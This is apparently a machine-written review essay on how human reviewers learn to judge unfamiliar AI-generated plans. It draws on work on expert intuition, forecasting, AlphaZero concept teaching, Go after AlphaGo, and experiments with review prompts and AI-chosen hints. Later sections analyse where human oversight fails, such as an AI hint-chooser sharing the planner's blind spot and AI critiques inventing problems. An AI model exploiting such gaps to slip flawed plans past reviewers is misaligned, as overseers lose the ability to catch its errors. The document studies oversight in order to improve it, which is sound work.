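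The usual explanation is that diagnosis depends on what a doctor knows about the disease in question rather than on a general skill of diagnosing. But a low correlation can also come from luck and crude scoring, because a single case is a very short test. Whichever explanation is right, an examiner needs many cases to find out who is good. If r is the correlation between any two cases, the expected correlation between average scores on two different sets of k cases is:

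kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, this gives 0.2 for one case, 0.56 for five and 0.80 for sixteen. If judging plans is anything like diagnosing patients, an employer who tests a new reviewer only on the hospital plan will learn very little about how that reviewer will handle the next one. A test of sixteen plans on different subjects would be much more informative.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

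Only some experts have good intuitions, even among those with equal experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of judgment, while Klein had spent his studying how well firefighters and other professionals decide under pressure. They expected to disagree but found that they agreed on most points.

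Kahneman and Klein both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of only one course of action, which fitted the kind of fire they recognised. They imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman and Klein argue that this works only if the environment contains regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and people have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

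Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using by asking them about particular babies, and later turned those signs into a course for new nurses. A few of the signs were the opposite of those that indicate infection in adults, so a nurse with twenty years on an adult ward could be reassured by signs of infection in a baby.

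People who pick stocks fail the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a share was cheap, its price would already have risen. Experienced firefighters may fail the second condition in a skyscraper whose heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged, because they have never fought such a fire.

A person can meet the conditions for expert judgment on some tasks and not on others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Job title and length of service are therefore poor guides to whether someone will judge a particular question well.

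Where cues are weak, a simple formula often does better than a professional. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgment with a mechanical rule. The rule was better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. Much of the rule's advantage came from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days.

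The first condition is weak as a practical test because people may not know how regular an environment is until they have seen whether anyone can predict it, a difficulty Kahneman and Klein acknowledge. Inferring from experts' failure that an environment has no useful cues is as circular as inferring shared elements from successful transfer.

### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

Some environments give people plenty of misleading feedback. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist who studied intuition, called these "wicked" learning environments and used "kind" for those where feedback is accurate and plentiful. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York hospital doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. The doctor felt patients' tongues and predicted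 typhoid, and the predictions were always right because the doctor's hands carried the disease from one tongue to the next.

Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they learned. In a kind environment, the two match apart from random error. They illustrate the mismatches with a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants:

| Mismatch | What happens to the manager |
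|---|---|
| Some cases are missing | The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed |
| The cases have changed | The best candidates stop applying, and the manager doesn't know it |
| The manager's choices affect the results | New employees get excellent mentors, so they do well partly for that reason |
| The cue is irrelevant | The manager judges people by their looks |

More experience won't necessarily correct errors of judgment, because people often don't see the results of the options they rejected. A manager who has hired a hundred people still doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have performed. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects an AI's plan rarely learns how it would have turned out. Experience can also reinforce an error. One doctor grew more confident each time he correctly predicted that a patient would develop typhoid, but he was infecting the patients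 himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

Hogarth and colleagues suggest building kind environments. In their experiments, people watched the outcomes of a simulated random process one after another before answering probability questions that most people get wrong, and their answers were quite accurate. A trainer could let reviewers approve or reject simulated plans and then show them what each plan led to. Reviewers would get the feedback that real work lacks, but they would learn the patterns of the simulation, which may differ from those of a hospital.

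### Political experts and scored forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert judgment in politics and economics over almost twenty years. Jason Collins describes in *Expert Political Judgment* how participants rated the likelihood of each of three outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election, and Tetlock then waited to see what happened. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events.

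Kahneman and Klein attributed poor long-term forecasts to the environment. They argued that history depends on accidents such as the sex of the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao, so for long-term forecasts "the task is simply impossible". This repeats the circular inference, though the argument about accidents gives it some independent support. Their explanation also leaves open whether people could learn to make better forecasts over shorter periods.

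The US intelligence agencies tested how far expert judgment reaches beyond familiar cases with four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the results of the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams. Each year, volunteers received 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities and could change them until the question closed. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour and others to a control group.

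The course taught general rules for estimating probabilities. One was to begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar cases. To estimate whether a government will fall by June, a forecaster might first look up how often comparable governments fall within six months, and only then consider this government's troubles. Forecasters also learned to revise an estimate in proportion to the strength of new evidence, to average independent estimates, and to watch for common biases.

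Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = 2(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, while one who says 50 percent always scores 0.5. The score for a question is the average over all the days it was open, so forecasters who realise the truth early get better scores.

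Trained forecasters' scores were a modest 6 to 11 percent better than the control group's, and the advantage appeared in all four years. Improving a score of 0.40 by 10 percent, to 0.36, is like giving a probability of 58 percent instead of 55 percent to an event that then happens. But an hour of training helped people forecast real events on many subjects over about nine months, much longer than most transfer experiments last. The result also shows that political events over such periods aren't completely unpredictable.

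The forecasters worked in something close to a kind environment, answering many questions with definite answers and seeing their scores and ranks. But feedback alone can't explain the difference between the trained and control groups, because the control group had the same questions and could also see its scores. If feedback had helped trained people learn to apply the rules, those who practised more should have gained more from the course, but Chang and colleagues found that practice and training contributed largely independently. People also chose how much to practise, so keener forecasters may have been better for other reasons. No group had training without scores, so the comparison can't show whether the course would work as well without them.

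Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, teamwork, and grouping the best forecasters together also improved accuracy in the project's first two years. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes the most accurate forecasters as open-minded people who were good at finding patterns and treated forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice. These traits correlate with accuracy, but that doesn't show that an ordinary forecaster who adopted the same habits would become as accurate.

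The repetition over four years is encouraging, but all four years came from one research team, and many participants stayed for more than one year. Chang and colleagues also analysed only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year. About two thirds of the volunteers in the last two years had some graduate education.

For reviewers, a larger difference is that a forecasting question specifies the event to think about. A trained forecaster would probably give a sensible probability if asked, "Will the old supplier close its production line before the new one delivers?" The reviewer of the hospital plan has to think of the question first, a skill the tournaments didn't test.

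### Why confidence outlasts accuracy

Limited expertise is much less dangerous if experts ask for help with unfamiliar cases, but to know when to ask, they need to become less confident as they become less accurate. Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested whether this happens by giving 118 doctors four written cases to diagnose, two easier and two harder. The doctors' diagnoses were correct 55 percent of the time on the easier cases and 6 percent on the harder ones. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

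The doctors weren't rating their confidence as a probability, so a 6.4 doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor expected to be right 64 percent of the time. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary practice. Even so, accuracy fell by almost nine tenths on the harder cases, while confidence fell by about one ninth.

Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that people can't tell from an intuition itself whether it came from long experience or from a crude rule of thumb. They judge it partly by how consistent the information behind it is, and weak evidence that repeats itself is very consistent. Suppose the hospital's managers, its finance office and the new supplier all tell the reviewer that the change will go smoothly. All three may be relying on the supplier's timetable, in which case the reviewer has one piece of evidence rather than three.

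Learning that their predictions are poor doesn't always make people less confident in them. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

Klein's experience was more encouraging, because good experts often notice when a case is strange. A doctor may see that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and start a deliberate search for the cause. Kahneman and Klein distinguish noticing an oddity in the case from noticing a flaw in one's own thinking, which even experts seem unable to do. Experts may therefore get no warning when a case looks ordinary, and the hospital plan looks like an ordinary change of supplier.

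Feedback seems to make a difference. Engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, often refuse to give opinions outside their own area. The forecasting project also improved people's calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. An employer could ask reviewers for probabilities and score them on plans whose outcomes are known. But good calibration on software plans wouldn't show that a reviewer is well calibrated on hospitals.

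It would therefore be unwise to let reviewers use their own confidence to decide which plans need a second opinion. In Klein's "premortem", a team looks for problems whether or not anyone has doubts. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has already failed disastrously, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. The method is based on the idea that people think of more criticisms when they take the failure as certain. Like the "consider the opposite" strategy, it could lead someone to ask what happened to the old supplier, even after finding nothing wrong with the plan.

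## What experts learned when taught concepts from a superhuman system

Chess masters rely heavily on patterns they have seen before, so they should struggle to find ideas that no human player uses. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four of the world's best players could learn such ideas from examples. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. This is probably the closest published experiment to the reviewer's situation, because the players studied curated examples from a system more capable than they are.

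AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves, so the researchers had to look for concepts in the numbers it computes. They then taught those concepts using only examples, without naming or describing them.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and estimates who is winning and which moves are promising. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, then selects one line of play and rejects many others. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Layer 19, where the researchers looked for many of their concepts, produces 16,384 activations.

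Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and represent it as a direction v, which is a list with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation in a position's list z by its weight and adding up the results gives the position's score on the concept, written v · z. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of some concept, positions in that line should score higher than positions in the rejected lines. The researchers therefore solve this problem:

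minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every step t and every branching point j

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is the list at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. The researchers look for the smallest weights that score the preferred line at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. Minimising the sum of the weights' sizes sets most of them to exactly zero, so the resulting direction is sparse, meaning the concept depends on only a few activations. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

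Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 3, 5 and 2 in the preferred line and 3, 1 and 1 in a rejected one. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because weights of zero would otherwise satisfy it. In this example, the preferred line must score at least 1 point higher. The first activation is the same in both lines, so it can't separate them. The second differs by 4, so a weight of 0.25 on it is enough. The third differs by only 1 and would need a weight of 1. The solution is v = (0, 0.25, 0).

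With thousands of activations and only a few lines to compare, many directions will separate the lines by chance. Comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones rules out some of these directions, but many of those left are useless or represent ideas people already know.

### From candidates to lessons

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, the researchers took positions from its games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each candidate concept, they then collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where the preferred line scored higher than a rejected one on that concept's vector, v.

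The researchers first kept only the concepts that were teachable, meaning another program could learn them from their prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the finished program's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

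In the reported examples, students learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Training on prototypes also improved their play on random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of what they learned was general chess skill rather than the particular concept.

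This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report that figure alongside the rule for choosing the student, so it isn't clear how many concepts were removed because the student didn't improve and how many because no earlier version of AlphaZero satisfied the rule.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers built one set of basic directions from positions in AlphaZero's games and another from positions in grandmasters' games, and tried to reconstruct each v as a combination of directions from each set:

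novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

The error is the squared distance between v and its closest reconstruction. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so of every 1,000 candidates, 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. Some grandmasters may still know the idea, because players may understand a plan they rarely get to use. The filters also limit the conclusions we can draw from the human test, since the grandmasters saw only ideas that a machine had already learned from a few examples.

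### The grandmasters' scores

The four participants were current or former world champions. Three studied three concepts each and the fourth studied four, and no two players studied the same concept. In the first phase, they chose a move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In the third, they chose moves in new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

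| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint, Schut's *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44 percent, which is 7 of 16. The published article gives 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits only 7 of 16. Either a puzzle was left out or one of the numbers is a misprint. The discrepancy hardly affects the combined final score, which would be 24 of 52, or 46 percent, with 16 puzzles.

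One puzzle shows how subtle the ideas were. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This is normally a bad trade, and White would be losing without the pawn's advance, but with it White has the better position.

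In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it. Yet Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Gick and Holyoak could grade people's descriptions of the idea behind two stories to check whether they had grasped it, but nobody can do that for a concept that even the researchers can't fully describe.

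The players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut's preprint discusses one concept that a grandmaster failed to learn, as well as puzzles in which a player considered AlphaZero's move but chose another, perhaps through overthinking. In those puzzles the player thought of the right idea, unlike most people who fail the tumour problem, but judged it worse than the alternative. A reviewer might similarly write "what happens to the old supplier?" on the form and still approve the hospital plan.

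Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the 11 additional correct answers over 13 concepts, but the standard error seems too small for the other results. The most even set of changes that fits those results is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three concepts with no change and two losses of one. That set gives a standard error of 0.32, and a less even set would give a larger one. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is still statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four. The players' individual answers are private, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

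### What else could explain the gain

The study had no control group, so the grandmasters might have done better on the second set of puzzles without learning any of the concepts. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, the second set may also have been easier by chance.

The players may instead have learned something general. After seeing AlphaZero repeatedly reject the obvious move, they may have looked harder for strange moves in every later puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already search for unusual ideas, so such a hint should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is plausible, but a player who starts with a score of 0 of 12 could still search much harder. The student networks also improved on random positions after studying prototypes.

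A few more puzzles could have shown whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or a general habit of looking for strange moves. Each grandmaster could have been tested, before and after the lesson, on concepts that only the other players had studied. A general habit would have raised scores on these puzzles too, but learning the particular concepts would not. Edmonds and colleagues made a similar comparison when they trained some students on locks of the opposite type.

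Even if the players did learn the concepts, the test measured near transfer. The lessons and the test puzzles both came from ordinary chess and were selected using the same direction v. The players also knew that the final puzzles belonged to the same study, although nobody told them which concept to use.

Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game, would make a harder test because it makes memorised openings useless but leaves ideas such as control of the centre intact. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used sparse directions to detect familiar human concepts in another chess network. When they found the directions using standard positions and applied them to Chess960, accuracy fell from 84 to 72 percent for a knight on a strong advanced square and from 86 to 75 percent for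 the use of pawns in the centre. The experiment tested a network rather than people, but it suggests that a direction can depend partly on the kind of position in which researchers found it, so the prototypes may share surface features as well as an idea. Grandmasters who could use a concept in Chess960 would show that they had learned more than those features.

Another difficulty is that a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. That standard is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, but it measures agreement with the system rather than understanding. A player could choose the right move for the wrong reason. And if AlphaZero played some type of position badly, a player who learned to copy its mistakes would still have scored well.

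Making people play on after the first move would test understanding better. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) developed such a test in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, mainly using language models as players. After each move, a chess engine considers up to three replies by the opponent, and the game continues with the reply that the player handles worst. A player who has memorised the main line without understanding the plan should soon make mistakes.

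Cui and colleagues used the test on 100 puzzles to compare kinds of help. Naming the relevant concepts, such as a fork (one piece attacking two others), usually did little to help the language models. Descriptions based on the engine's best moves and the likely replies helped more, and the raw list of those moves and replies generally helped most. A player can learn from a concept what to look for without learning what to do about it. They warn against relying on language models instead of people in such evaluations, so these results are only weak evidence of how grandmasters would learn.

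Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and they did not retest the grandmasters later. No published follow-up appears to have tested whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts or used them in tournament games.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Records of professional Go cover years of real games, which the chess experiment lacked. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. During the match it played a move that it estimated a human would choose 1 time in 10,000.

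According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of Go players' moves stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine of the same kind as AlphaGo became available. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, at a gain of two points. Younger players improved much more than older ones. The timing suggests that players gained much less from watching AlphaGo win than from using an engine to analyse positions they chose themselves.

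Other things also changed in those years, but a natural experiment supports the idea that the engines caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may affect players in other ways, and players were not randomly assigned to it. Still, this is a better comparison than any in the grandmaster experiment, and it concerns real games.

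Professionals can memorise what an engine recommends, so better moves don't necessarily mean that they understood the engine's ideas. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research in which human moves matched those of a superhuman program much more often from 2017. Either memorisation or understanding would produce this increase. Shin and colleagues also found that players' moves became more novel, and that novelty was associated with higher quality. This is harder to explain by copying alone, although a move that is new in human games can still come straight from an engine.

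In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 go games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that superhuman programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in players' opening moves. Beheim measured only the first few moves of each game, so players may still have changed how they handle the fights that follow.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked at those later fights in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used an engine to estimate tension, their term for how strongly the groups of stones and disputed areas on the board depend on one another. When tension is high, a single move can affect several unsettled fights at once. Tension was stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its old level.

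The rise in tension began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although the paper's title suggests that AI caused it. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with earlier, weaker Go programs, but they compared periods rather than players with and without access to the programs. Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, and random moves produce even more, so higher tension isn't in itself a sign of skill. Professionals don't seem to have copied only superficial habits from engines, since their moves have not come to resemble engines' moves in simple ways, such as distance from the previous move. They still make more errors as fights accumulate in the late middle game, while engines' error rates stay low, so professionals seem to have adopted a more complicated style without fully mastering it.

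Unlike the reviewer, these professionals could consult the engine every day for years, and they got clear feedback from games on whether its ideas worked. Their improvement doesn't show what a short course of examples would achieve.

### A strategy that people passed on

An experiment with a control group shows that people can learn a strategy by watching a machine and then use it on new problems. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), 1,155 people made ten moves through networks of linked nodes, where each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept several small losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in groups without a machine discovered this strategy. A program found it within five minutes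 by practising on 1,000 networks.

Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In a randomly chosen half, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of the program. Each later player chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, watched that player's moves on four networks without any explanation in words, copied them, and then tried the same networks alone. Each then solved new networks, and the next generation could watch those moves.

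The first generation to learn from the machines scored about 405 points more on the new networks than the same generation in the human-only populations. Three generations later, among players who had never seen a machine play, the advantage was still about 229 points. In nine of the fifteen populations that started with machines, every generation included players who used the best strategy, while in the other six it died out. About 30 to 50 percent of the people in each generation after the machines described the strategy in writing.

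This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the grandmaster study, since it had a comparison group and measured success in points rather than by agreement with the machine. But the idea was much simpler than AlphaZero's and can be stated in one sentence. The new networks looked like the old ones and appeared in the same session, so this was again near transfer. Players could also see demonstrators' scores before choosing whom to learn from, and 87 percent chose the best one available. An idea whose benefits appear only years later would probably spread less easily.

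### From one AI model to another

People who use several AI systems may also apply what they learned about one to another. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), Wang, Zhang and Lim tested a way to help them do this correctly. (XAI stands for explainable AI, methods for showing people why a system gives a particular answer.) In their experiments, people learned how one model makes predictions and then had to understand a related one. One pair of models predicted heart disease and diabetes risk, and another predicted two kinds of air pollution.

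The explanations gave each factor a weight. Suppose a model adds 3 points of heart risk for each unit of body mass index above the average, and 20 points for chest pain, while a second model adds 3 and 2 points to the risk of diabetes. These numbers are invented. A separate explanation of the second model would list both weights again. A transferable explanation would add only that chest pain counts a tenth as much as before. In general, the new weights are:

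new weights = A × old weights + b

In the example, A leaves the first weight unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1, and b is zero. Wang and colleagues keep the number of such changes small so that people have less to remember.

Participants who received these explanations followed the second model's decisions more faithfully than those who received separate explanations or an explanation of only one model. They were also better at remembering the factors and describing how the two models differed, although the method took more mental effort. Without such help, people may assume that the second model works like the first. Wang and colleagues cite research by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations of one AI system affected people's decisions in other areas, which could cause negative transfer.

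The experiments tested whether people understood what a model would predict, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. Participants given the transferable explanations also didn't have to do the hardest parts of transfer, which were noticing that the two models were related and working out which parts corresponded. Someone who already understood both models had done that for them.

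## What would have to carry over to judge an unfamiliar AI plan

People who review an AI system's plans usually have to notice for themselves which of their lessons applies, and then work out how. Suppose a region pays the owners of its gas-fired power stations a yearly fee to stand ready for cold evenings, when demand is highest. An AI system proposes to end the fee. Stations would then earn money only by selling electricity, at prices that can rise very high when power is scarce. The plan is 300 pages long, and in most years it would save households money. The fee would end in the first spring. After the second winter, a committee would review the results and could bring the fee back if there had been shortages.

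Two of the oldest stations run for about ten days a year, so they can't cover their costs without the fee. Their owners would close them in the first summer and sell the turbines, and a new station takes four years to build. By the time the committee meets, restoring the fee would not bring the stations back. The region would have given up its old reserve before the new market had been through a hard winter.

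Six months ago, the reviewer took a one-afternoon course that used twenty one-page plans about software, leases and factory moves, including some near misses. The one concept it taught was not to give up the old arrangement before knowing that the new one works. The concept fits the power plan exactly, but no page mentions closures, so the reviewer has to infer them from a table of running hours and a list of costs 150 pages away. The plan also includes a review date and a way to bring back the fee, which could reassure someone who has learned to look for a way back.

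### How far the plan is from the lesson

The scores below compare the lesson and the task on Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions, from 0 (the same) to 2 (very different). Another person might score some dimensions differently.

| Dimension | In the lesson | With the power plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | a principle, with questions to ask about each step | the same principle, without the questions | 1 |
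| Performance change | a correct verdict | a written objection that identifies the stations | 1 |
| Memory demands | every plan is about going back | nothing points to the concept | 2 |
| Knowledge domain | software, leases, factories | electricity markets | 2 |
| Physical context | a training room | the reviewer's office | 1 |
| Temporal context | the same afternoon | six months later | 1 |
| Functional context | an exercise | a decision that affects a whole region | 2 |
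| Social context | a trainer who welcomes objections | officials who want the plan approved | 1 |
| Modality | one page of text | 300 pages with tables and forecasts | 1 |

The total is 12 out of 18, but the separate scores are more useful because the dimensions may not matter equally. A trainer can lower several of the scores by having reviewers practise on long documents, at their own desks, some weeks after the lesson, but the distance in subject matter is harder to reduce.

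### Three ways to miss a flaw

Over many plans, the chance that a lesson leads a reviewer to catch a flaw is the product of three parts:

chance of catching the flaw = c × n × a

Here c is the chance that a taught concept covers the flaw. If one does, n is the chance that the reviewer notices that it applies, and a is the chance that a reviewer who notices then applies it correctly. With invented values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, the reviewer catches 14 percent of flaws:

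0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144

Suppose the employer adds a question to the form, "What can't we get back, and when will we know that we don't need it?", and this raises n to 0.8. The reviewer then catches 38 percent:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384

The second figure may be too high. Reviewers who think of the concept unaided probably know more about power stations than those who need the question to prompt them, so a may fall as n rises. If a falls to 0.6, the reviewer catches 29 percent.

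Different kinds of training change different parts:

| Training or aid | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Practice on memory games | none |
| Teaching more concepts | raises c |
| Comparing varied examples | raises n |
| A question on the form | raises n |
| Teaching reviewers about electricity markets | raises a, and perhaps n |
| Near misses | raise a and reduce wrong objections |

If no taught concept covers a flaw, the chance is zero however high the other two parts are. Suppose the new market also lets a company that owns four stations switch one off to raise the price the other three receive. A reviewer who knows economics may object, but the lesson on irreversibility won't help them see this flaw.

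Adding reviewers with the same training doesn't solve this problem. Ten reviewers working independently, each with n = 0.3 and a = 0.8, would catch 94 percent of the flaws that their concepts cover, since all ten would miss only 0.76¹⁰, or 6 percent. But those concepts cover only 60 percent of all flaws, so the reviewers would catch 56 percent of the total. To catch more than 60 percent, the employer needs reviewers who have learned different things.

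### Prompts for checking AI plans

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts help people find flaws in AI plans. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Each plan came with a draft that followed it. Three plans contained a planted flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and the other two were sound.

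One group had to state the assumptions behind at least one step. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no prompt. Everyone then wrote comments on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the comments identified the flaw.

People who had to state an assumption accepted flawed work least often, and people with the what-if prompt accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt. Participants still considered the what-if prompt more helpful, so an employer who chooses a prompt by asking reviewers which one they like may choose the worse one.

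When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, they reported that the assumptions prompt made accurate comments less likely than no prompt did. But this analysis also reverses the raw results' order of the four groups and makes flawed plans look easier to judge than sound ones. This may be because the statistical model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, the assumptions prompt did help, and its advantage over no prompt was significant. Until someone confirms what the model predicted, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

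It also tested only part of the reviewer's problem. Nobody had taught the participants a concept, so there was nothing to transfer, and they could check each plan against a source text of at most about a thousand words. For the power plan, stating an assumption would work well if the reviewer chose the right step, which is ending the fee in the first spring. That step assumes the stations will still be there two winters later.

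### Letting an AI system choose the hint

An employer could have an AI system read each plan and choose a question for it, such as "Is anything in step 4 impossible to undo?", instead of putting the same question on every form. That would supply the hint that most people needed in the radiation problem.

But the reviewer then depends on the system's choice. Suppose the right hint raises n to 0.8, while a wrong one lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1, because the reviewer examines what the hint mentions and then stops. If the system chooses correctly with probability h, then on average:

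n = 0.8h + 0.1(1 − h)

On these invented figures, hints help overall if the system is right more than about 29 percent of the time. This average can mislead, because a system that overlooked the closures when it wrote the plan, or a similar system with the same gap, will probably overlook them again when it chooses the hint. For such flaws, h may be close to zero, and the reviewer's chance of catching them would fall from 14 percent to 5 percent.

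*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small study of scientific peer review that suggests how a shared hint could narrow attention. Four people read the same AI critique of a paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have led all four to weigh the same issues, which would remove much of the benefit of having four reviewers. With one paper and four people, the agreement could also be due to chance.

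*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also invented problems. An invented problem does little harm if the reviewer can check it in five minutes, but for the power plan, checking might take a week of calls to station owners.

Another approach is to show the plan in a form that makes its gaps easier to see, without anyone choosing a concept. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat record of an AI agent's work with a diagram of its steps. In one task, the agent read a list of existing reviews but did not use it to filter out old ones. People could hardly detect this from the finished spreadsheet, but the diagram showed no link between the two steps. A similar diagram of the power plan could put the end of the fee and the committee's meeting on one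 timeline. It would not show the closures, because nobody had written them into the plan.

### Advice that people can't check

Whether hints are safe depends on what people do when an AI system is wrong about something they don't understand. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, then questioned an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. It was right on three of each person's four questions.

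Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have reached 75 percent by always accepting the model's answer. On the 192 questions where the model's original answer was wrong, participants were right 72 times, or 38 percent. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them in only 40 of the 72, or 21 percent of the 192 questions.

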